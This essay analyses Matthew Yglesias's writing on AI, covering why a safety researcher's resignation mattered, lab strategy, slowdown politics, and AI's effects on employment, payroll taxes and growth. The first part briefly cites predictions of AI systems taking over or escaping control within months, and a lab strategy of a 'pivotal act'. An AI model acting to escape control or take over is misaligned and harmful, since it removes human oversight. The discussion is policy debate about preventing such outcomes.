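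A week later Yglesias published his plan to save the world from rogue AI. He wanted to explain to "jaded safety-heads", who had been giving the same warning for years, why this resignation was such a big deal, and to everyone else why most people in the industry who agreed with Coxon were not quitting. He also wanted to advise AI professionals with safety concerns and to propose an "order of operations" for preventing a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement, but he was not trying to convert sceptics.

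Yglesias thinks Coxon's resignation had an effect because people judge beliefs by behaviour. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have all said many times that AI could be incredibly risky, but they kept building it. The public therefore took their warnings for marketing, or for an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Some on the left saw the warnings as a distraction from job losses and algorithmic discrimination. Coxon acted on his fear by resigning, and people could understand that.

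Economists call a resignation like Coxon's a costly signal. A chief executive who wants publicity has a reason to talk about danger whether or not he believes in it, so listeners learn little from the talk. Very few people would give up a senior job at Anthropic for publicity. Coxon's resignation is therefore evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. The public's rule of thumb also implies that the thousands of employees who stayed are not worried, which is unreliable, since Hubinger stayed while publicly agreeing with Coxon.

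Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gave the resignation itself less credit for the spread of fear. He had seen it as a fairly innocuous event, one more researcher quitting over safety. In his account, people had tried for years to raise alarm about AI without much effect, but the public became more receptive in 2026, partly because of the security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and partly because of mathematical breakthroughs such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. He argued that fear then spread because it is the simplest story to tell.

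Yglesias also thought the Hugging Face breach and other security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had helped make people ready to listen, but that "the biggest thing" was that Coxon had quit. Lambert's account better explains why people started paying attention, because earlier researchers had sent the same signal by resigning and few people outside the field had noticed. Yglesias's explanation is more useful for what happened after that, since a man who had given up his job was much harder to dismiss than a chief executive.

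### Hype, money and eccentrics

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects as clearly false all the theories Yglesias described about AI companies exaggerating the danger for profit. Alexander writes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in many cases before there was an industry, and that the theories would make incredibly stupid corporate plots. His best evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more, and about 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

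Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article for The American Prospect, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so quickly. Amodei's long record of warnings does not rule this out, since he could have believed in the danger for years and still have found a slowdown convenient in 2026. A company's motive does not determine whether a slowdown is wise, but it is a reason for legislators to check who gains from the details of a slowdown.

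Wimbish and Dayen also asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. Laws on competition, consumer protection and utilities can do a lot about prices and dishonest business practices. But they mostly apply after someone has been harmed, which is also the weakness of the fire code.

Yglesias objected to how opponents of regulation argue. They make the people who have worried longest about AI sound like "big weirdos", or point out that the fear comes from mainstream science-fiction writers and film-makers. He thought both descriptions were accurate but that neither was an argument against the fear. He added that these eccentrics had shown a lot of foresight about technology and business, and that many had become very rich. People aren't puzzled that founders of successful long-shot companies also tend to be a bit odd.

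The analogy with founders explains well why the early worriers were unusual, but it is weaker as a reason to believe them. Someone who joined an AI company early and made a fortune was right that AI would become powerful and valuable, but the fortune is not evidence that AI will escape control.

### Why most worried employees stay

Yglesias went back to 2015 to explain why people with Coxon's fears keep their jobs. Google was then "the only A.I. game in town", though it ran its AI work as a quasi-academic project without much urgency. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they feared that a powerful and dangerous technology would belong to one self-interested company. Some of the founders' ideas have since changed, and safety advocates now mostly agree that complete openness is undesirable because a company should test a model privately before releasing it.

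This history helps explain the decision to stay. Someone who joined the industry to keep a less careful company from controlling AI has no obvious reason to leave when the technology becomes more dangerous. This is the baton argument with a rival company in place of China. The results since 2015 are not encouraging. The founders feared what Google might do alone, so they started a competitor. Anthropic, whose staff share many of the same fears, is now another. Each entrant could plausibly claim to be more careful than the company it was worried about, but together they produced the race that Yglesias wants to restrain.

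People who stay can also hope to influence the product. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the constitution that describes it. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team studying how soon transformative AI might arrive and how badly it might go. Carlsmith formed his views on the danger before he took the job, so he is a counterexample to the idea that people worried about AI stay away from AI companies.

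Whether such people do any good depends partly on what their employer does with its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a critic who writes as CA23 argues from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and "burn its lead", using its time advantage over competitors for alignment research. Finally, it would let AI improve itself and attempt a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from building something dangerous. If CA23 is right, Anthropic's plan is close to what a researcher recommended when making small talk with Yglesias in 2022, which was to build a safe system first and have it pre-empt the unsafe ones.

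CA23 grants that the strategy has advantages. Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy, and the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead over competitors that it could use for safety work. That is very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for well over a decade. If the estimate is right, the best argument for working at the most careful company is much weaker, although the smaller benefits remain.

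In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Yglesias had been more doubtful a month earlier. He was not sure that everyone with safety concerns should quit pre-emptively, even though one man's departure had done so much for public understanding. The public learned something from the first resignation that it had not believed before. It would learn much less from the hundredth, but each one would still remove a person who might object to a dangerous decision. Bengio's advice is more persuasive if mass departures would slow the companies down, which depends on how easily they could replace the people who left.

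### Who has to move first?

Yglesias wanted his order of operations to prevent a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement, which is a narrower target than AI research as a whole. His 2022 objection to a national ban does not automatically apply to restricting such a sprint, because a government could restrict that one activity and leave the rest of the industry free to compete with China.

In the days before his column appeared, however, companies and politicians were each telling the other to act. Amodei had called for AI developers to "pace the frontier", meaning they should coordinate to slow progress. Kyle Saunders (2026) reported in *AIPolitics 29* that David Sacks, who had built the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, replied that Anthropic was the frontier and should go ahead. On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in two television interviews that he opposed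 a moratorium. He warned about China and said the companies were responsible for making their products safe.

Sacks had a point, since no law requires Anthropic to train its next model as fast as it can. But one company slowing down would do little to slow frontier AI development if its competitors are only weeks behind. The companies would have to slow down together, and competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The companies had asked for a bill to address this, and according to Saunders, Congress had already written one. But the House was due to vote that week on a different bill, about who pays for electrical substations.

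Johnson's warning about China was the same argument Yglesias had made in 2022 against a ban. It is much weaker against an agreement that includes China, which a reader had proposed in the September mailbag. The reader saw an international deal as the only way to avoid a race between companies and nations, but feared that a slowdown would wreck the economy. Yglesias set aside the governance question and answered the economic one.

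An agreement of that kind would normally take years to negotiate. But Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, predicted in November that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

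## What does Slow Boring expect AI to do to jobs and growth?

During the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, Yglesias told readers that machines were not taking their jobs. He now expects AI to eliminate a large part of white-collar work. He thinks his earlier claim was right, and he has cited it as a reason to consider his new prediction.

### The automation myth

In *The automation myth*, an article for Vox, Yglesias (2015) disputed American politicians' fears that robots were taking jobs. Barack Obama had linked high unemployment to ATMs and airport check-in kiosks, and Marco Rubio was warning about the rise of the machines. Yglesias argued that if robots were taking jobs, output per worker would be rising fast, but it was rising more slowly than it used to. It had grown fastest between 1948 and 1973, when washing machines, trucks and automatic telephone switches put many people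 out of work. Yet in those years total employment grew by more than half, average hours fell by about 6%, and wages rose more than two points a year faster than inflation.

He thought the real danger was too little automation. Obama's economic advisers had calculated that the average household would have earned $30,000 more if productivity had kept growing at its postwar pace, but only $9,000 more if inequality had stayed at its 1973 level. Faster productivity growth would let the country lower the retirement age and lengthen holidays. Equitable Growth's blog post *Must-Read* recommended the article but criticized its headline and suggested adding that robots were not taking jobs "(at least, not yet)".

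Ten years later, Yglesias (2025) defended that judgement in *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, citing the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who had a job.

| Date | Share with a job |
|---|---|
| Spring 2000 | nearly 82% |
| Autumn 2003 | about 78.6% |
| Spring 2007 | 80.2% |
| Winter 2009–10 | just below 75% |
| Four years later | 77.1% |
| January 2020 | 80.6% |
| June 2023 | 80.9% |

He attributed the missing jobs to weak demand. Policymakers feared inflation after 2008 and settled for a slow recovery, but in 2020 they chose differently and employment bounced back. Demand played a smaller part in the 2015 article than he remembered. Most of the article's argument was about productivity, and weak sales mainly explained why companies weren't buying new equipment. Still, the figures support him. Employment returned to its 2007 level with the kiosks still in place, which would not have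 happened if they had permanently destroyed those jobs.

Yglesias first established what he called his "bona fides", then wrote that it was time to think seriously about AI-induced job displacement. The employment figures show that he was right to doubt a weak story about automation, which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who is alarmed by every new technology. But they can't show that AI is different, which has to be argued from what AI can do.

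### Bank tellers and payroll taxes

Two months after that essay, in his Slow Boring column on politicians and AI, Yglesias criticised the kind of reassurance he had once offered. JD Vance had told Ross Douthat that people in the 1970s expected the ATM to put bank tellers out of work, and that there are now more tellers than when it was invented. Yglesias replied that teller employment peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. He concluded only that the timing of technological change is hard to predict. The figures also fit a little awkwardly with his Vox article, because teller jobs were already declining when Obama talked about ATMs in 2011, which made them a reasonable example even though Obama was wrong about the labour market as a whole.

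Vance also suggested that truck drivers might work better hours and get more sleep. Yglesias pointed to the driverless taxis already operating in several American cities and wrote that the economic promise of self-driving trucks is that they will eliminate drivers' jobs. "Lying to people won't help," he wrote. He noted that Vance would never accept productivity as a sufficient answer on trade. Moving car-parts production to Mexico made the American industry more productive, but it also took away some towns' whole purpose.

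His most specific worry was about tax. Social Security and Medicare, the federal programmes that pay for pensions and for older people's health care, depend on payroll taxes. A more productive country can support its retired people more easily, but these programmes collect money from wages rather than from national income as a whole. Revenue is therefore

tax rate × payroll's share of income × national income.

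To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose national income grows by 10%, from 100 to 110, while payroll's share of it falls from 50% to 40%. Payroll drops from 50 to 44, so at a constant tax rate, payroll tax revenue falls by 12% even though the country is richer. With 10% growth, this revenue falls whenever payroll's share ends up below about 45.5%. All other income rises from 50 to 66, so there is plenty of money to tax, but Congress would have to vote to tax it. Yglesias called this a "dumb, avoidable problem" and added that somebody does have to avoid it.

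Brookings' *Future tax policy* supports his view of the risk, warning that even modest displacement of workers could strain public finances just as more people need help. The Cato Institute (2026) rejects the premise that AI is accelerating a shift of income from workers to owners of capital. If Cato is right, payroll will roughly keep pace with the economy and AI will make pensions easier to fund, as Yglesias hoped in 2015. The size of the funding shortfall depends almost entirely on payroll's share of income, and nobody knows how much AI will lower that share.

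### Cheap entertainment, expensive houses

Yglesias also expected AI to make some things more expensive through what economists call Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises in one industry, wages there rise too, and employers elsewhere must match them to keep their staff, even if their own workers produce no more. Yglesias illustrated this with Agatha Christie, who recalled that in her youth she couldn't imagine being too poor to have servants or rich enough to own a car. Higher productivity in factories later made cars cheap and pushed up wages elsewhere, which made servants expensive.

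Construction could be the next case. Its productivity has generally fallen since the 1960s, and AI will affect office work first. AI also won't remove the rules that limit building where people most want to live. Yglesias feared a future of abundant digital entertainment and scarce housing, which he found less appealing than Christie's.

This is hard to reconcile with his fear of mass job loss. Cost disease raises building wages because builders have better-paid alternatives. If AI destroys those alternatives, some former office workers will train as builders, and building wages should fall. Houses could still get more expensive if the owners of AI companies bid up the price of land, but that would be a problem of zoning and inequality.

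Yglesias conceded that he had already favoured most of his remedies, such as taxing pollution and scrapping costly regulations, ten or fifteen years earlier. He wrote that his ideas "aren't good enough or creative enough", and asked what tax system would suit a world in which labour had lost much of its value. The policy analyst Matt Bruenig doesn't think more creativity is needed. In the introduction to *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig 2026), he argues that most people at any given time don't work anyway, and that governments already know how to support them with benefits, free education and guaranteed health care. That is a good answer to how to spend the money, but the United States would still have to raise it from something other than wages.

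### The debate with Demsas and Lee

In July 2026 Yglesias defended his forecast on The Argument, his podcast with Jerusalem Demsas. Their guest was Timothy B. Lee, a former Vox colleague who had republished Yglesias's essay on job loss in his own newsletter, Understanding AI. Lee had offered to come on and argue after hearing Yglesias say in passing that economists were wrong about AI and jobs.

In Slow Boring, Yglesias writes that ordinary people are anxious about their jobs and that AI industry leaders expect to replace human workers altogether in the long run, while some economists and journalists think this is overhyped. He sided with "the savvy industry insiders and the ignorant masses", arguing that economists rely too heavily on 250 years of industrial history and neglect everything that came before it.

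Demsas and Lee expected AI to displace workers at about the pace at which the economy normally changes. They argued that most jobs are bundles of tasks, so when software takes over some of them, people spend more time on the rest. The show notes for The Argument's *Why AI might not replace us after all* also list a segment on the O-ring theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, production is a series of steps, and one bad step can ruin the whole product. Suppose a product needs ten steps, each done correctly 90% of the time. If AI raises nine of them to 99%, the chance that all nine go right increases from about 39% to 91%. Careful human work on the tenth step is then worth more than twice as much, because it is much less likely to be wasted.

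Under the theory, the last human keeps the job only while AI is worse at the last step. Once AI is better at it, the same multiplication makes keeping a person very expensive. The disagreement is therefore about how long some steps will still need humans. Lee's own answer, according to the show notes, was "all about timescales".

Demsas and Lee also believe that people will pay extra for human contact. Yglesias thought this was too optimistic about human beings. He argued that a robot can't replace a footballer like Lionel Messi, but most people aren't stars at anything, and "half of them are below average". This is a stronger argument against the idea that workers will keep their jobs by being excellent than against the view of the economist Adam Ozimek, who made the case for the "human touch" on a podcast from EIG, a Washington think tank. Ozimek's hopeful example was Olive Garden, a chain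 of mid-priced restaurants, where customers may simply like having a person serve them, even if the waiter isn't a star. Yglesias's argument is more convincing for work that customers never see, such as processing insurance claims.

His complaint about history has some support in economics. David Ricardo worried two centuries ago that machinery could hurt most workers, and the Industrial Revolution proved him wrong. But according to The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), the economist Paul Samuelson argued in a 1989 paper that technology can produce the result Ricardo feared. It hasn't done so in the past 250 years, but throughout that time machines were bad at most of what people do.

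Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, described a $425,000 public bet on whether AI will bring economic growth of 15%, with mostly AI researchers betting that it will and mostly economists betting against them. Yglesias shares the researchers' view of the technology and objects to being called a doomer for it. He described his position as extreme optimism about making toil unnecessary, provided someone manages the change so that most people benefit.

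### What the labour market shows

So far the American data look much more like the world Demsas and Lee describe. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among graduates aged 25 and over, the group most threatened by mass white-collar job losses, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. In September, Smith (2026) found in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that employment among people of prime working age was close to its record high and that software developers were a growing share of the workforce.

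The unemployment rate makes the economy look somewhat better than it is. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, and Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which lost a million people in a year. Hourly pay rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%. But if AI were causing people to give up looking for work, more of them should be saying that they want a job and can't find one. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted work fell by 547,000 in November, and only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

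Yglesias's 2015 test has a similar result. Payrolls had been growing by 67,000 a month, or about 0.5% a year. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The periods don't match exactly, but output per worker seems to have been growing by about 1.6% a year, which doesn't suggest that machines are replacing people en masse.

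Some narrower groups show signs of trouble. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, Casey Newton cited official figures showing that employment fell by 0.2% in 18 occupations exposed to AI and rose by 0.8% everywhere else. The Dallas Fed found that workers under 25 had suffered most in exposed sectors, because employers weren't creating entry-level jobs. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Financial companies and related businesses have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025.

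Newton's guest, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, believes AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, but thinks a weak labour market explains nearly all the trouble young people are having. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2022, hiring slowed, and employers with many applicants could demand more experience. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) similarly points to weak summer hiring of teenagers in industries that AI barely affects. Yglesias made a very similar argument about the Obama years.

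The strongest evidence for Yglesias's current view concerns what AI can do rather than what employers have done with it. Jason Furman had a staff of about 35 when he ran Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that ten people with AI could now do most of that staff's work, and he worries about the young economists who learned their trade by doing it. Many of his former colleagues disliked the claim. If he is even roughly right, offices could shrink a great deal before AI improves any further, and national statistics would show little until they did, just as bank teller employment looked healthy right up to 2007.

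Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting AI's effect on productivity, offers a middle forecast. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. About 164 million Americans have jobs, so that is roughly 137,000 jobs a month. This would be painful, but about 22.5 million people lost their jobs in the spring of 2020, and Edwards says the labour market recovered within three years, once people had money to spend again.

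One segment of the podcast was called "Channeling 2015 Matt: just run a hotter economy", after Yglesias's old remedy for unemployment, which was to increase demand. The pandemic shows that this can work very well. But restaurants that reopened in 2021 needed waiters again, whereas a company that has automated its claims department won't rehire the clerks just because its sales improve. More demand would help the clerks only if other employers wanted their skills, and Yglesias now doubts that they would.

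### Would a slowdown sink the economy?

The mailbag reader who wanted an international slowdown feared a different kind of job loss, caused by a recession when the AI boom ended. According to Smith, the Trump administration shares this fear, which is one reason it opposes a slowdown.

Yglesias answered that this is "partial equilibrium thinking", in which people change one thing and hold the rest of the economy fixed. They see that data-centre construction accounts for a large share of recent growth, subtract it, and conclude that growth would otherwise have been tiny. But the electricians, steel and savings now going into data centres "would not otherwise sit idle". Other builders would hire the electricians, and cheaper borrowing would make more of their projects worthwhile.

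Economists' estimates of how much AI investment contributes to American growth vary widely. Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. Goldman Sachs's chief economist said AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year. James Knightley of the bank ING attributed about half of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment, before subtracting imports. Imports explain much of the difference between the estimates, since a server made in Taiwan adds to American investment but not to American output. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that AI spending added 0.73 points to growth of 2.1% in early 2026, and would have added more without imported parts.

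Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle what happens if the spending stops. Let c be the contribution of AI investment to growth, and r the share of it that other activity replaces within the year. Growth then falls by

(1 − r) × c.

The subtraction, which would cut growth from 2.1% to about 1.4%, assumes that r is zero. If half the resources move to equally valuable uses, growth is about 1.7%. Yglesias is clearly right that r isn't zero, so the argument is about how quickly it approaches one.

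Some conditions favour him. Unemployment is at 4% and the labour force is shrinking, so other employers are short of workers. But a data centre can't be turned into an apartment block, and the housing rules he complains about would keep many freed builders from working where homes are most needed. *The Economist* credits AI with about a million new American jobs, many of them in building its infrastructure (quoted in Reece, 2026). It put layoffs attributed to AI at about 200,000. The new jobs would be the first affected by a sudden stop.

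His own table contains a worse precedent. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, resources did sit idle: the share of prime-age Americans with a job fell by more than three percentage points over three years and still hadn't fully recovered by 2007. He could reply that policymakers allowed this, as he says they did after 2008, and that next time they could cut interest rates or spend more. But with inflation at 3.7%, they would have less room than they had in 2020. A gradual, announced slowdown would give workers and investors time to move, and a restriction on training the most advanced models could leave companies free to keep building data centres for the models they already sell.
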